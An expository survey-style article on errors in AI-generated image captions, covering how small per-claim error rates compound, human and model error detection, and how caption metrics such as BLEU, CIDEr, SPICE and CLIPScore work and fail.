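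On the film frames, the four older models did worse than the least popular human descriptions, as measured by how close they were in meaning to the description people liked best. The five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the most popular human descriptions. They also made almost none of the errors Murlidaran and Eckstein looked for, such as inventing, overlooking or misidentifying objects.

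So models have become much better at saying briefly what is going on in a picture. But this test would miss many of the errors in the two audits. It counted an overlooked object only if the best human description mentioned it, and it had no category for a wrong colour or number. A sentence about the gist also has few details to get wrong, and the newer models were told to leave out objects that don't help to explain the scene. Gemini 3 could therefore do almost perfectly on film frames in this test, even though 88% of Gemini-3-Pro's long captions for film frames contain an error.

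### How small error rates add up

A long caption can be wrong somewhere even if nearly everything in it is right. Suppose that each claim is true with probability $p$, and that an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. A caption with $n$ claims is then entirely correct with probability $p^n$. At 98% accuracy per claim and 30 claims, that is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. The share of captions in which every checked claim is right is the all-correct rate, and it falls quickly as captions get longer:

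| Accuracy per claim (%) | All-correct rate, 10 claims (%) | All-correct rate, 30 claims (%) | All-correct rate, 50 claims (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 60 | 21 | 8 |
| 98 | 82 | 55 | 36 |
| 99 | 90 | 74 | 61 |
| 99.9 | 99 | 97 | 95 |

Human descriptions in DOCCI contain nearly fifty items on average, so fifty claims is not an extreme case. A captioner would have to get about 99.8% of its claims right for 95% of its 30-claim captions to be free of errors.

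The same arithmetic applies to sentences. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025), in *HalDec-Bench*, had annotators check captions of web images and MSCOCO photographs one sentence at a time. They found an error in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 7.6% of Gemini-3-Pro's. Those are low rates, but GPT-5's captions averaged 4.5 sentences and Gemini-3-Pro's averaged 5. If the errors are independent, about 26% of GPT-5's captions and 33% of Gemini-3-Pro's contain at least one. (The labels have errors of their own. When Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 sentences, 97% of the labels were right, and a 3% error rate is not negligible next to 6.5%.)

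Independence is a strong assumption, but we can test it with the counts from Wang and colleagues. If errors fall on captions at random, with an average of $m$ per caption, about $e^{-m}$ of the captions should have none. The 200 nature captions contain 69 errors, so $m$ is 0.345 and the predicted share is 71%. The annotators found no errors in 74%. For charts, the same calculation predicts 38%, but the annotators found no errors in 59%.

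| Images | Errors per caption | Captions without errors, predicted (%) | Captions without errors, observed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nature photographs | 0.35 | 71 | 74 |
| Charts | 0.96 | 38 | 59 |
| Screenshots | 1.37 | 25 | 32 |
| Film frames | 3.07 | 5 | 12 |
| Film posters | 2.88 | 6 | 10 |

In every row, more captions had no errors than the random model predicts, so the errors must cluster in the others. This is probably because some images are harder than others, and because one misreading can lead to more, as when a captioner misreads the scale of a chart and then gets every value wrong. The counting method probably adds to the effect, because a single mistake that affects three places in the text needs three corrections.

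The 2017 captions show a different pattern. Excluding the 264 captions unrelated to their pictures leaves 750 captions with 1,001 errors. If those errors were independent, 26% of the captions would have none, and the actual share was 27% (202 of 750). Errors therefore seem to have been close to independent within short captions that had something to do with their pictures. The clustering in that audit is all in the unrelated captions, where nearly everything was wrong.

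Because errors cluster, average accuracy alone is not enough to work out the all-correct rate. If 100 captions contain 100 errors in total and the errors fall at random, about 37 captions will have none. If ten captions have ten errors each, the other 90 will have none. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but someone who needs reliable captions would much prefer the second, particularly if the ten bad captions are easy to recognise.

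Error-free captions are therefore worth counting directly, and some researchers now build a similar requirement into their scores. For example, *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that models often pass individual checks on a caption but fail when all the essential ones have to hold. However, a captioner can raise its all-correct rate by saying less, so the rate is only meaningful alongside a measure of how much the caption covers.

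### Why models overlook real errors

If captions usually contain only one or two errors, it would help to have a model that finds them. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking more than ten models to copy out a caption and mark the words that were wrong. They scored the result with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of marked words that really were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that the model marked):

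$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Qwen3.5-397B had the best score on Gemini-3-Pro's real errors, at 0.13. About 15% of the words it marked as errors were actually wrong, and it found about 16% of the wrong words. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.07.

The models did far better on errors that Wang and colleagues had planted. The researchers had one language model change some of the facts in the corrected captions and a second look for the changes without seeing the image. They discarded any change the second model found and repeated the process with feedback on what had been too easy. The remaining errors should have been hard to spot from the text alone, yet Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.66 on them and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45.

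The scoring method might explain a little of this gap. The formula is undefined for captions without errors, and about 37% of the real captions have no errors. If those captions counted as zero, even a perfect detector would score only 0.63, which is still nearly five times the best real score.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a planted error is a local change to a clean text, while a real one arises from the way the model produced the caption. This makes sense because a planted error can land on any detail, including one that every model recognizes easily. A captioner's own errors fall on details that it recognized poorly or filled in with what is usually there, and another model with similar training is likely to have trouble with the same details. In one screenshot of a Mac, the caption mentions a Safari icon in the dock. The icon is normally there but is missing from this picture,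 and most of the models failed to mark the error.

Saito and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. They had models rate how well single sentences fitted an image, and measured how often a correct sentence got a higher rating than an incorrect one (guessing would score 50%). Gemini-3-Pro scored 85% on captions by ShareGPT, an older and weaker captioner, but 54% on its own. GPT-5 also fell from 85% on ShareGPT's captions to 60% on Gemini-3-Pro's, so the drop isn't limited to models judging their own captions. Better captioners make fewer errors, but their remaining errors are harder to find.

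False claims also seem easy to miss partly because they fit the usual patterns of language, which gives a checker little reason to stop at them. Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image, so that the picture gave no useful information, and measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to the sentence. Incorrect sentences tended to get higher probabilities than correct ones.

Planted errors are still useful for comparing error-finding models. The models that did best on them also tended to do best on real errors, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But results on planted errors can't be used to estimate how many real errors a model will catch.

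### What readers notice

People are better than models at spotting caption errors, at least when the caption is one short sentence and they know it may be false. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) made MSCOCO captions false by replacing one noun with another from the same broad category, such as "dog" with "bird". For each image, they kept the false caption to which a neural captioner assigned the highest probability. They then showed 984 image-caption pairs to 738 English speakers, with three people judging each pair.

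A majority of the three readers correctly judged 94.5% of the false captions, but all three did so for only 78.9%. These figures imply that a single reader caught, on average, between 89% and 91% of the planted errors. All three missed some errors. They accepted "Blue and banana large birds on tree with metal pot", in which "banana" had replaced "orange", and a caption describing a cat lying next to "an opened keyboard" that was really a laptop.

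These errors were relatively easy to spot, because Shekhar and colleagues changed only nouns that at least two of the original annotators had used. Each error therefore concerned something prominent in the picture, more so than a detail such as the colour of a shirt.

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used real model errors in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*. They took captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small multimodal model, and picked one false and one accurate sentence for each of 60 images. Each of the 27 participants looked at an image for six seconds. The image then disappeared, and a sentence came up one word at a time, 750 milliseconds per word. Participants had to say whether the sentence matched the image.

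Participants were right 84% of the time. They correctly rejected 91% of false sentences when the error was in a relation, 89% when it was in an object and 86% when it was in an attribute such as number or state, though these differences were too small to rule out chance. Since all three figures are above the overall 84%, participants must have done worse on the accurate sentences. While looking for errors, they seem to have wrongly rejected about one in five of these.

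Zhu and colleagues recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. When participants caught an error, the wrong word had triggered a stronger response than an accurate word did, starting about a tenth of a second after it appeared. When they missed an error, the response was not measurably different from the response to an accurate word. A program trained on the recordings could distinguish caught errors from accurate sentences almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing with missed errors. Each participant missed only about seven errors, so the study could have failed to detect a weak response. Still, the recordings show no sign that people noticed something odd in the errors they missed and then decided to ignore it.

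Psychologists were studying a similar failure long before AI captioners existed. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most will say two, even if they know it was Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, warned 98 students that some questions might be unanswerable and offered "can't say" as an option every time. The students still gave answers like "two" to 49% of the distorted questions. Some of them may not have known the facts, since a similar group could supply the right name only 70% of the time. But ignorance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, and in later experiments it shrank only slightly when money was at stake.

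One explanation, partial matching, is that readers compare a sentence with what they know only until enough of it fits, and "Moses", "animals" and "Ark" are enough. Speckmann and Unkelbach review earlier experiments in which the effect was stronger when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and disappeared when the name was Nixon. The effect was also weaker when the name came at the start of the sentence, where it got more attention.

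Partial matching would explain why most people accept the red shirt in the frisbee caption. The woman, the throw, the dog and the park all match, and a red shirt is as ordinary as a blue one. People would notice an elephant in the park, as they notice Nixon in the Moses question. This is an analogy, since the Moses experiments test sentences against memory and a caption has to match a picture, but it fits the audits, which found that the typical error in a modern caption is a plausible but wrong detail in an otherwise accurate description.

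The layout of long captions makes errors even easier to miss. Saito and colleagues found that the opening sentence, which usually sums up the scene, contains the fewest errors, and that most captioners make the most errors in the second to fourth sentences. Someone who checks the beginning against the picture and then skims the rest therefore checks only the most reliable part carefully.

Smooth writing may also make readers less likely to notice errors. *Is less readable liked better?* describes an experiment in which Song and Schwarz found that people noticed the Moses error more often when the question was in a hard-to-read font. Other researchers have had contrary results with hard-to-read text, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

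Errors are much harder to catch in everyday conditions than in the experiments. Zhu and colleagues' participants knew that they had to judge every sentence, and half of the sentences were false. The nature captions that Wang and colleagues audited contain one error in about 430 words. A sighted reader might go through two or three captions without meeting an error and has little reason to keep checking, while blind readers can't check the captions against the images at all.

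## Scores that count shared words

In an audit, a person must compare every caption with its image. Researchers who want to score thousands of captions after each change to a system mostly use programs that compare the system's captions with reference captions written by people. The five most widely used metrics are BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE. The first four count shared words or phrases, and SPICE counts shared statements. None of them uses the image, so a false claim lowers the score only if it makes the caption less like the reference captions.

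To see how they work, take the reference caption "a man in a black shirt plays a guitar on a stage" and two captions for the same picture:

- "A man in a red shirt plays a guitar on a stage" is false.
- "A musician dressed in black performs with his guitar" is true (assuming that his trousers are black too).

All the metrics worked through below score the false caption higher.

### BLEU

Machine translation researchers developed BLEU to compare a program's translation with human ones. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, it calculates the share of the caption's n-grams that also appear in a reference. Chen and colleagues give the formula that the MSCOCO evaluation server uses:

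$$CP_n=\frac{\sum_i\sum_k \min\big(h_k(c_i),\ \max_j h_k(s_{ij})\big)}{\sum_i\sum_k h_k(c_i)}$$

Here $h_k(c_i)$ is the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in the caption for image $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the *j*-th reference for that image. The minimum in the numerator, known as clipping, stops a caption like "the the the" from getting a perfect score. If no single reference uses "the" more than once, only one of the three counts as a match.

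A very short caption could still have high precision, so BLEU adds a brevity penalty $b$ and then takes a geometric mean:

$$\text{BLEU-}N=b\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log CP_n\Big),\qquad b=\min\big(1,\ e^{\,1-l_S/l_C}\big)$$

$l_C$ is the total length of the captions, and $l_S$ is the total length of the references, using the reference closest in length to each caption. Only captions shorter than their references lose points.

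In the red-shirt caption, 11 of the 12 words match. The wrong word spoils every n-gram that contains it, which leaves 9 of 11 two-word sequences, 7 of 10 three-word sequences and 5 of 9 four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty:

$$\text{BLEU-4}=\Big(\frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{7}{10}\cdot\frac{5}{9}\Big)^{1/4}\approx 0.73$$

The musician caption shares four of its nine words with the reference ("a", "in", "black" and "guitar") but no two-word sequence, because the reference has "in a black" rather than "in black". A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Some versions of BLEU replace the zeros with small positive numbers, but the caption would still score far below 0.73.

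BLEU also can't distinguish an error from a harmless change of wording. Replacing "black" with "dark" gives the same score, 0.73, as replacing it with "red". The position of a change affects the score more than its meaning does. Replacing "stage" with "street" gives a higher score, 0.90, because the last word of a sentence belongs to fewer n-grams than a word in the middle.

Extra references help with legitimate variation but can also hide an error. If a second person wrote "a musician with a red guitar performs on a stage", both "red" and "a red" would appear in a reference, and the score of the red-shirt caption would rise to 0.77.

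Chen and colleagues note that BLEU works poorly on single sentences, where long n-grams rarely match. BLEU pools the n-gram counts over a whole collection of captions, so one caption without matches doesn't reduce the overall score to zero.

### ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE comes from research on automatic summaries, where leaving things out is a major concern, so it emphasises recall. The version used for captions, ROUGE-L, finds the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this list by the length of the reference gives recall $R$, and dividing it by the length of the caption gives precision $P$. The score combines them:

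$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P},\qquad \beta=1.2$$

For the red-shirt caption, the list contains 11 of 12 words and the score is 0.92. For the musician caption, it contains "a", "in", "black" and "guitar", so precision is 4/9, recall is 4/12 and the score is 0.37. Allowing gaps keeps the true caption from scoring zero, but the caption still gets no credit for words like "musician" that the reference doesn't contain.

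METEOR was meant to fix that. It pairs words in the caption with words in the reference, and accepts synonyms, words with the same stem and listed paraphrases as well as exact matches. It then counts the chunks, which are unbroken runs of matched words in the same order. If $m$ is the number of matches and $ch$ the number of chunks, the score is

$$\text{METEOR}=\Big(1-\gamma\Big(\frac{ch}{m}\Big)^{\theta}\Big)\cdot\frac{P\,R}{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R}$$

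where $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are fixed settings. The red-shirt caption has 11 matches in two chunks. How much METEOR helps the musician caption depends on its word lists. If they don't link "performs" to "plays", that word counts as unmatched, just as "red" does in the false caption. METEOR has no way of knowing that one mismatch is a contradiction and the other is a matter of style.

### CIDEr

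*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduces a metric designed for image captions. It measures how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe the image, and it differs from BLEU in two main ways.

One is that CIDEr gives more weight to n-grams that are unusual in the collection as a whole. The weight of n-gram $k$ in reference $s_{ij}$ is

$$g_k(s_{ij})=\frac{h_k(s_{ij})}{\sum_l h_l(s_{ij})}\ \log\frac{|I|}{\sum_{p\in I}\min\big(1,\sum_q h_k(s_{pq})\big)}$$

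The fraction is the n-gram's share of the sentence. The logarithm is of the number of images in the collection, $|I|$, divided by the number whose references contain the n-gram. A word that appears in every image's references gets a weight of log 1, which is zero.

The other difference is that CIDEr averages over all $m$ references, so an n-gram earns more if more people used it:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c_i,S_i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\frac{\mathbf g^n(c_i)\cdot\mathbf g^n(s_{ij})}{\lVert\mathbf g^n(c_i)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf g^n(s_{ij})\rVert},\qquad \text{CIDEr}=\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{CIDEr}_n$$

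The vector $\mathbf g^n$ lists the weights of all n-grams of length $n$ in a sentence. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. This cosine is 1 if the vectors are proportional and 0 if they share no n-grams.

The weighting makes sense for checking whether a caption is about the right picture, but it can reduce the penalty for a false colour. Suppose, with invented word frequencies, that a collection has 1,000 images. "Guitar" and "stage" each occur in the references for 10 images, "plays" in 50, "shirt" in 100, "black" and "red" in 200 each, "man" in 400, "in" and "on" in 800 each, and "a" in all of them. For single words, the red-shirt caption then gets a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.92 when all words count equally, because colours are common in captions and CIDEr gives common words less weight. Longer n-grams would lower the total, as they do in BLEU. CIDEr's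 weak penalty for false details became a practical problem when developers trained captioners to maximise the score, and some of the stronger captioners invented more objects.

Vedantam and colleagues expected people to exploit the metric, for example by repeating words that were likely to be right to raise a caption's basic CIDEr score. They therefore made CIDEr-D, which clips repeated n-grams, requires the correct form of each word and penalises differences in length. A caption that is 12 words longer than a reference keeps only about 14% of its score against that reference, so CIDEr-D is unsuitable for comparing a paragraph with a one-sentence reference. CIDEr-D scores are also multiplied by 10. The MSCOCO server uses this version, which is usually just called CIDEr.

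Vedantam and colleagues tested the original CIDEr metric by showing workers a reference and two other sentences, without the image, and asking which of the two was more similar to the reference. With 48 references per image, CIDEr agreed with the workers' overall choice 84% of the time. With the five references that were usual at the time, BLEU-1, which counts only single words, agreed 76% of the time. But the workers never judged whether a caption was true. Vedantam and colleagues say that the description people like best is often not the most typical one, and that CIDEr is meant to find the typical one.

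### SPICE

In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) argue that shared n-grams are neither necessary nor sufficient for two captions to mean the same thing. They compare "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" with "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". With the first as the reference, the second gets a BLEU-4 score of about 0.42, almost entirely because both contain the phrase "standing on top of a". Two other captions describe the same pan of chopped vegetables without sharing a word.

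SPICE therefore turns captions into sets of statements before comparing them. A parser works out the grammar of each sentence, and a set of rules converts the result into a scene graph, which records objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A person would probably break the guitar reference down into eight statements:

- four objects: man, shirt, guitar, stage
- one attribute: the shirt is black
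- three relations: man in shirt, man plays guitar, man on stage.

SPICE merges the statements from all the references into one set. If $T(c)$ is the set of statements in the caption, $T(S)$ the set in the references and $\otimes$ picks out the matches, then

$$P=\frac{|T(c)\otimes T(S)|}{|T(c)|},\qquad R=\frac{|T(c)\otimes T(S)|}{|T(S)|},\qquad \text{SPICE}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Synonyms count as matches, but a statement with one wrong part gets no credit. In the red-shirt caption, seven of the eight statements match, so the SPICE score is 7/8, or 0.88. The musician caption contains perhaps four statements (musician, guitar, musician in black, musician performs with guitar), of which only "guitar" clearly matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/8 and the score is 0.17. SPICE therefore gets this pair wrong as well, at least with one reference. Unlike BLEU, though, it isolates the error in a single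 statement about colour.

That makes it possible to score systems on colours or numbers alone. Among the 2015 systems that Anderson and colleagues analysed, Microsoft's scored slightly higher than the human captions on colours (0.063 against 0.055), but no system came near the human captions on counting (0.005 for Google's against 0.095). These scores are low partly because each image in that test had 40 reference captions, and no single caption can cover everything they state.

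SPICE ignores grammar, and its accuracy depends on its parser. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, scrambled the word order of human captions and found that SPICE and CIDEr were comparatively bad at penalising the result. They also cite earlier work in which SPICE gave high scores to long sentences that repeated the same clause.

For a reader who wants to know whether a metric can detect errors, the most direct evidence comes from Berger and colleagues. They took captions from MSCOCO and Flickr30k that a model had written and a person had then corrected, and checked how often each metric gave the corrected version the higher score. After they removed the pairs without any change, 4,344 remained:

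| Metric | Corrected caption scored higher (%) |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU-4 | 49.8 |
| ROUGE | 53.1 |
| CIDEr | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 66.3 |
| SPICE | 67.6 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. BLEU-4 may do so badly partly because many individual captions share no four-word sequence with a reference, so both versions score zero. This problem affects CIDEr less, since it also counts matching single words, but CIDEr was still right only 54% of the time.

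Combining the five metrics doesn't help much either. Berger and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of them to human ratings. On a separate set of ratings for Flickr8k captions, the combination had a correlation of 43.7 (100 is perfect), compared with 44.9 for SPICE alone. The metrics compare the same caption with the same references, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The 2015 MSCOCO challenge

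In spring 2015, the organisers of MSCOCO invited teams to caption its test images. They kept the reference captions on the evaluation server and limited each team to five submissions, to keep teams from tuning their systems to the test set. Human judges then assessed captions from 15 of the systems, along with human-written captions and randomly chosen ones. Anderson and colleagues put the total at 255,000 judgements, which is three answers to each of five questions about 17 sets of captions for 1,000 images.

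Two of the questions decided the winner: whether a caption was at least as good as a human one, and whether it passed as written by a person. The other three covered correctness, detail and similarity to a human description. Vinyals and colleagues, whose Google system tied for first place with one from Microsoft, report both kinds of result:

| Measure | Google's system | Human captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
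| CIDEr | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.530 | 0.484 |
| METEOR | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| At least as good as a human caption (%) | 27.3 | 63.8 |
| Passed as written by a person (%) | 31.7 | 67.5 |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.84 |
| Detail (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.43 |
| Similar to a human description (%) | 23.3 | 35.2 |

Google's system beat the human captions on all four automatic scores and lost on all five human measures, usually by a lot. (The human captions reach 63.8% on the first question because ties count in their favour. Two equally good sets of captions would both come out above 50%.)

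The metrics differed in how low they ranked the human captions. With 40 references per image, those captions came third of 16 on METEOR, sixth on CIDEr, 11th on ROUGE and 13th on BLEU-4. With five references, they came eighth on CIDEr. When Anderson and colleagues computed SPICE on the 1,000 images the judges had seen, the human captions came first.

A Microsoft team had run into the same problem in 2014. In *Rapid Progress in Automatic Image Captioning*, Platt reported that the team's system had beaten a human baseline on BLEU, 21.05% to 19.32%, but told readers to take this with "a gigantic boulder of salt". People rated the system's caption as the same as or better than the human one for only 23.3% of the images. For one image, the system correctly wrote "A cat sitting on top of a bed", but the human caption also mentioned a person behind an open laptop and the cat looking at the screen.

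### Why common wording wins

People describe the same image in different words, and a person's caption gets no credit for a good description that the other annotators didn't use. A system that always writes the most common description doesn't have this problem.

A small calculation shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose that 60% of people would call the guitarist "a man", 20% "a musician" and 20% "a performer". A system that always writes "man" matches a randomly chosen reference 60% of the time. A person who chooses a word the way people do matches it only $0.6^2+0.2^2+0.2^2=44\%$ of the time. This holds for any set of word frequencies $p_i$, because

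$$\sum_i p_i^2\ \le\ \max_i p_i$$

With four such choices in a row, made independently, the system would match all four 13% of the time and the person less than 4% of the time. The person would score lower because people vary their wording, even though both descriptions could be equally true.

This fits the human ranks in the challenge. BLEU-4 depends on exact sequences of up to four words, so it should lower the scores of varied wording most, and it gave people their lowest rank. METEOR accepts synonyms and ranked people much higher. More references should also raise human scores, because rarer wordings are then more likely to appear in at least one. Chen and colleagues scored one set of human captions against five references per image, then against 40 for a smaller set of images, and BLEU-4 rose from 0.217 to 0.471.

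The scores also show how little people's captions of the same image overlap. CIDEr-D has a maximum of 10, which a caption could reach only if every reference used the same words. The human captions scored 0.854 and the winning system scored 0.943, so "better than human" here means that the system's captions overlapped slightly more with the references, although both overlaps were small.

Systems of that period favoured common wording. Word-by-word training teaches a captioner which words annotators use most often, and the search for the most probable sentence then removes much of the remaining variety. Cui and colleagues found far more rare words in human captions than in those of three well-known captioners. The difference was so large that a simple program they trained to distinguish human captions from machine ones tended to classify strings of random words as human because they contained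 rare words.

### When BLEU rises and people see no improvement

Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, tested how well a captioner could do with common wording alone. Their simplest method copies a caption from the training data. It finds the 90 training images most similar to the new picture and collects their captions, about 450 in all. It then picks the most typical one, meaning the caption that shares the most n-grams, on average, with the 125 captions most like it.

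They compared this with two systems that generate sentences. One first detects words that probably belong in the caption, then arranges them into candidate sentences, and finally uses a separate network to choose the sentence that best fits the image. The other is a recurrent network much like Google's. A fourth system combined the two. For 1,000 images, five judges each saw the picture with a system's caption and a human one, without knowing which was which, and said which was better:

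| System | BLEU | At least as good as the human caption (%) | Captions copied from training data (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word detection and image matching | 25.7 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Recurrent network | 25.7 | 29.0 | 60.3 |
| Both combined | 27.3 | 34.2 | 61.3 |
| Copying the most typical caption | 26.0 | 27.6 | 100 |

Copying got a higher BLEU score than either of the separate systems, but the lowest human rating of all. Taking a random caption from the single most similar image scored only 11.2, so most of the method's success came from choosing the typical caption.

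The two separate systems had the same BLEU score, but the share of captions that judges rated at least as good as the human ones was five percentage points higher for the first system. Combining the systems raised BLEU by 1.6 points to a new record on MSCOCO but barely changed that share. The share rated strictly better than the human captions fell from 7.8% to 5.7%.

Devlin and colleagues couldn't identify the exact cause of the mismatch, but they suspect that the recurrent network's tendency to reuse captions was part of it. For a plate with a sandwich and a cup of coffee, the network produced "a close up of a plate of food", while the word-detection system named both items. The equal BLEU scores also hid a difference between images. On the fifth of the images least like the training data, the word-detection system scored 20.9 and the recurrent network 18.8. On the fifth most like it, they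 scored 29.9 and 32.0. The word-detection system is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly needs captions for unusual pictures.

### What overlap scores can still measure

It would be wrong to conclude from all this that overlap scores are worthless. Vinyals and colleagues defend them as a guide during development, because an improvement in the scores generally meant a better captioning system. The early improvements were large enough for a crude measure to detect:

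| Captions for the MSCOCO development images | BLEU-4 | CIDEr (×100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random captions | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Copied from the most similar image | 9.9 | 36.5 |
| Google's first neural system | 27.7 | 85.5 |
| Google's system for the 2015 challenge | 32.1 | 99.8 |
| Human captions | 21.7 | 85.4 |

The first four rows are in a sensible order, and only the human captions are clearly in the wrong place. Similarly, Vedantam and colleagues compared five early systems and found a correlation of 0.98 between the share of comparisons each system won according to CIDEr and the share it won according to people. However, those people again judged how similar the captions were to reference captions.

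Human captions also distort the best-known statistics against these metrics. Anderson and colleagues calculated how closely each metric followed the human judgements in the 2015 challenge. They used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line:

| Metric | At least as good as human | Correctness | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
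| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

BLEU-4's correlation of 0.05 may understate how well it ranks systems, because the calculation includes the human captions as a sixteenth point. The judges rated those captions far above every system, but BLEU-4 put them near the bottom, and one such point can cancel out a good correlation among the other 15. The same point probably inflates SPICE's correlation, since SPICE puts the human captions well ahead. The correlations with correctness are respectable for all five metrics, and they are less affected because the human captions were not so far ahead of the best systems on correctness. The case for SPICE is still stronger, since it was the only one of the five to pick out the five best systems.

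These scores are still unreliable for judging a single caption. Anderson and colleagues compared them with expert ratings of individual captions in Flickr8k and found a Kendall's tau of 0.14 for BLEU-4, 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.45 for SPICE, compared with 0.73 between the human raters themselves. SPICE had a large advantage over CIDEr in ranking systems, but was barely ahead of it here.

Overlap scores are practical because a program can score captions repeatedly at almost no cost, whereas collecting 255,000 human judgements for every change to a captioner is infeasible. Human studies are also hard to reproduce, as Vedantam and colleagues point out, while the same program always gives the same score to the same captions and references. But researchers don't always use the same program or prepare the data in the same way. Chen and colleagues built the MSCOCO server partly because implementations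 differed. Even so, Cui and colleagues later measured a tau of 0.29 for CIDEr on the Flickr8k ratings, where Anderson and colleagues had found 0.44.

The scores were therefore most useful when captions typically described the wrong thing entirely. They are much less useful now that the typical error is a wrong detail, such as a shirt's colour, because correcting it hardly changes the BLEU score.

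Researchers have been slow to give up these scores. Berger and colleagues reviewed 314 captioning papers from 15 major venues and found 71 automatic metrics, but since 2015 the same five had been far more common than any other. Their share was falling by 2023, the last year in the trend analysis. More recent papers still use them, some for specialised tasks. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines CIDEr as a measure for descriptions of traffic scenes, and *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing* (2025) applies it to text about the quality of machine output. *An Ensemble Model with Attention Based Mechanism for Image Captioning* (2025), which tests on Flickr8k and Flickr30k, highlights a METEOR score of 0.604. Comparing this with the 2015 winner's 0.254 doesn't show how much captions have improved,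 because the images and references are different and the version of METEOR may be too.

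## Scores that match text directly to the image

Since 2021, researchers have been able to score captions with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image and a text match, instead of relying on word overlap. Scores built on CLIP need no reference captions and follow human ratings more closely than word overlap does. But CLIP learned to match captions to pictures, which it can often do without getting the details right.

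### How CLIP and CLIPScore work

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length (512 numbers in the version described here). Each list is a point in a shared space. Training moves matching images and captions closer together and mismatched ones further apart. The training data were 400 million captioned images, collected from the web with 500,000 search queries.

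During training, the model works through batches of $N$ images with their captions. If $v_i$ is the point for image $i$ and $c_j$ the point for caption $j$, training reduces

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v_i,c_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\cos(v_i,c_j)}}$$

The cosine measures closeness, as in CIDEr, and $s$ is a scaling factor. The loss is near zero when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second term of the same form compares each caption with the images in the batch.

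Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used the trained model as it was. They put the words "A photo depicts" before a caption, ran the caption and the image through the two networks, and calculated

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

In practice, the cosines lay between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying them by 2.5 gives scores from roughly 0 to 1. A caption with a cosine of 0.30 gets a score of 0.75. A single consumer graphics card scored about 4,000 captions a minute.

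If reference captions are available, a variant called RefCLIPScore uses them too. It finds the reference $r$ whose point is closest to the caption's, and takes the harmonic mean of that closeness and the CLIPScore:

$$\text{RefCLIPScore}=\frac{2ab}{a+b},\qquad a=\text{CLIPScore}(c,v),\quad b=\max\big(\max_r\cos(c,r),\,0\big)$$

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a caption scores well only if it is close to both the image and at least one reference.

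### What a score gains without references

A true caption no longer loses points for using different words from other people's captions. CLIPScore's correlation with the expert ratings for Flickr8k was 0.51 (Kendall's tau), compared with 0.45 for SPICE, the best of the five overlap metrics. RefCLIPScore reached 0.53.

The advantage is greatest where no good references exist. Hessel and colleagues tested the metrics on 2,800 ratings of image descriptions from Twitter, using the text of each tweet as a makeshift reference. CLIPScore had a tau of 0.48, and the best metric that relied on references alone had 0.15. (The raters could see the images, so they were estimating how useful a description would be to a blind reader.)

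A model trained on so much of the web might have memorised the test images. To check this, the researchers used 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, each with captions from two systems. CLIPScore matched the majority's choice of caption for 86% of the photographs, compared with 72% for always choosing the shorter caption.

On news photographs, however, CLIPScore matched human choices between two captions only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR. News captions are full of names and events that can't be confirmed from a picture. The comparison also favoured METEOR because the annotators had to choose the caption closer to the published one, which METEOR used as its reference.

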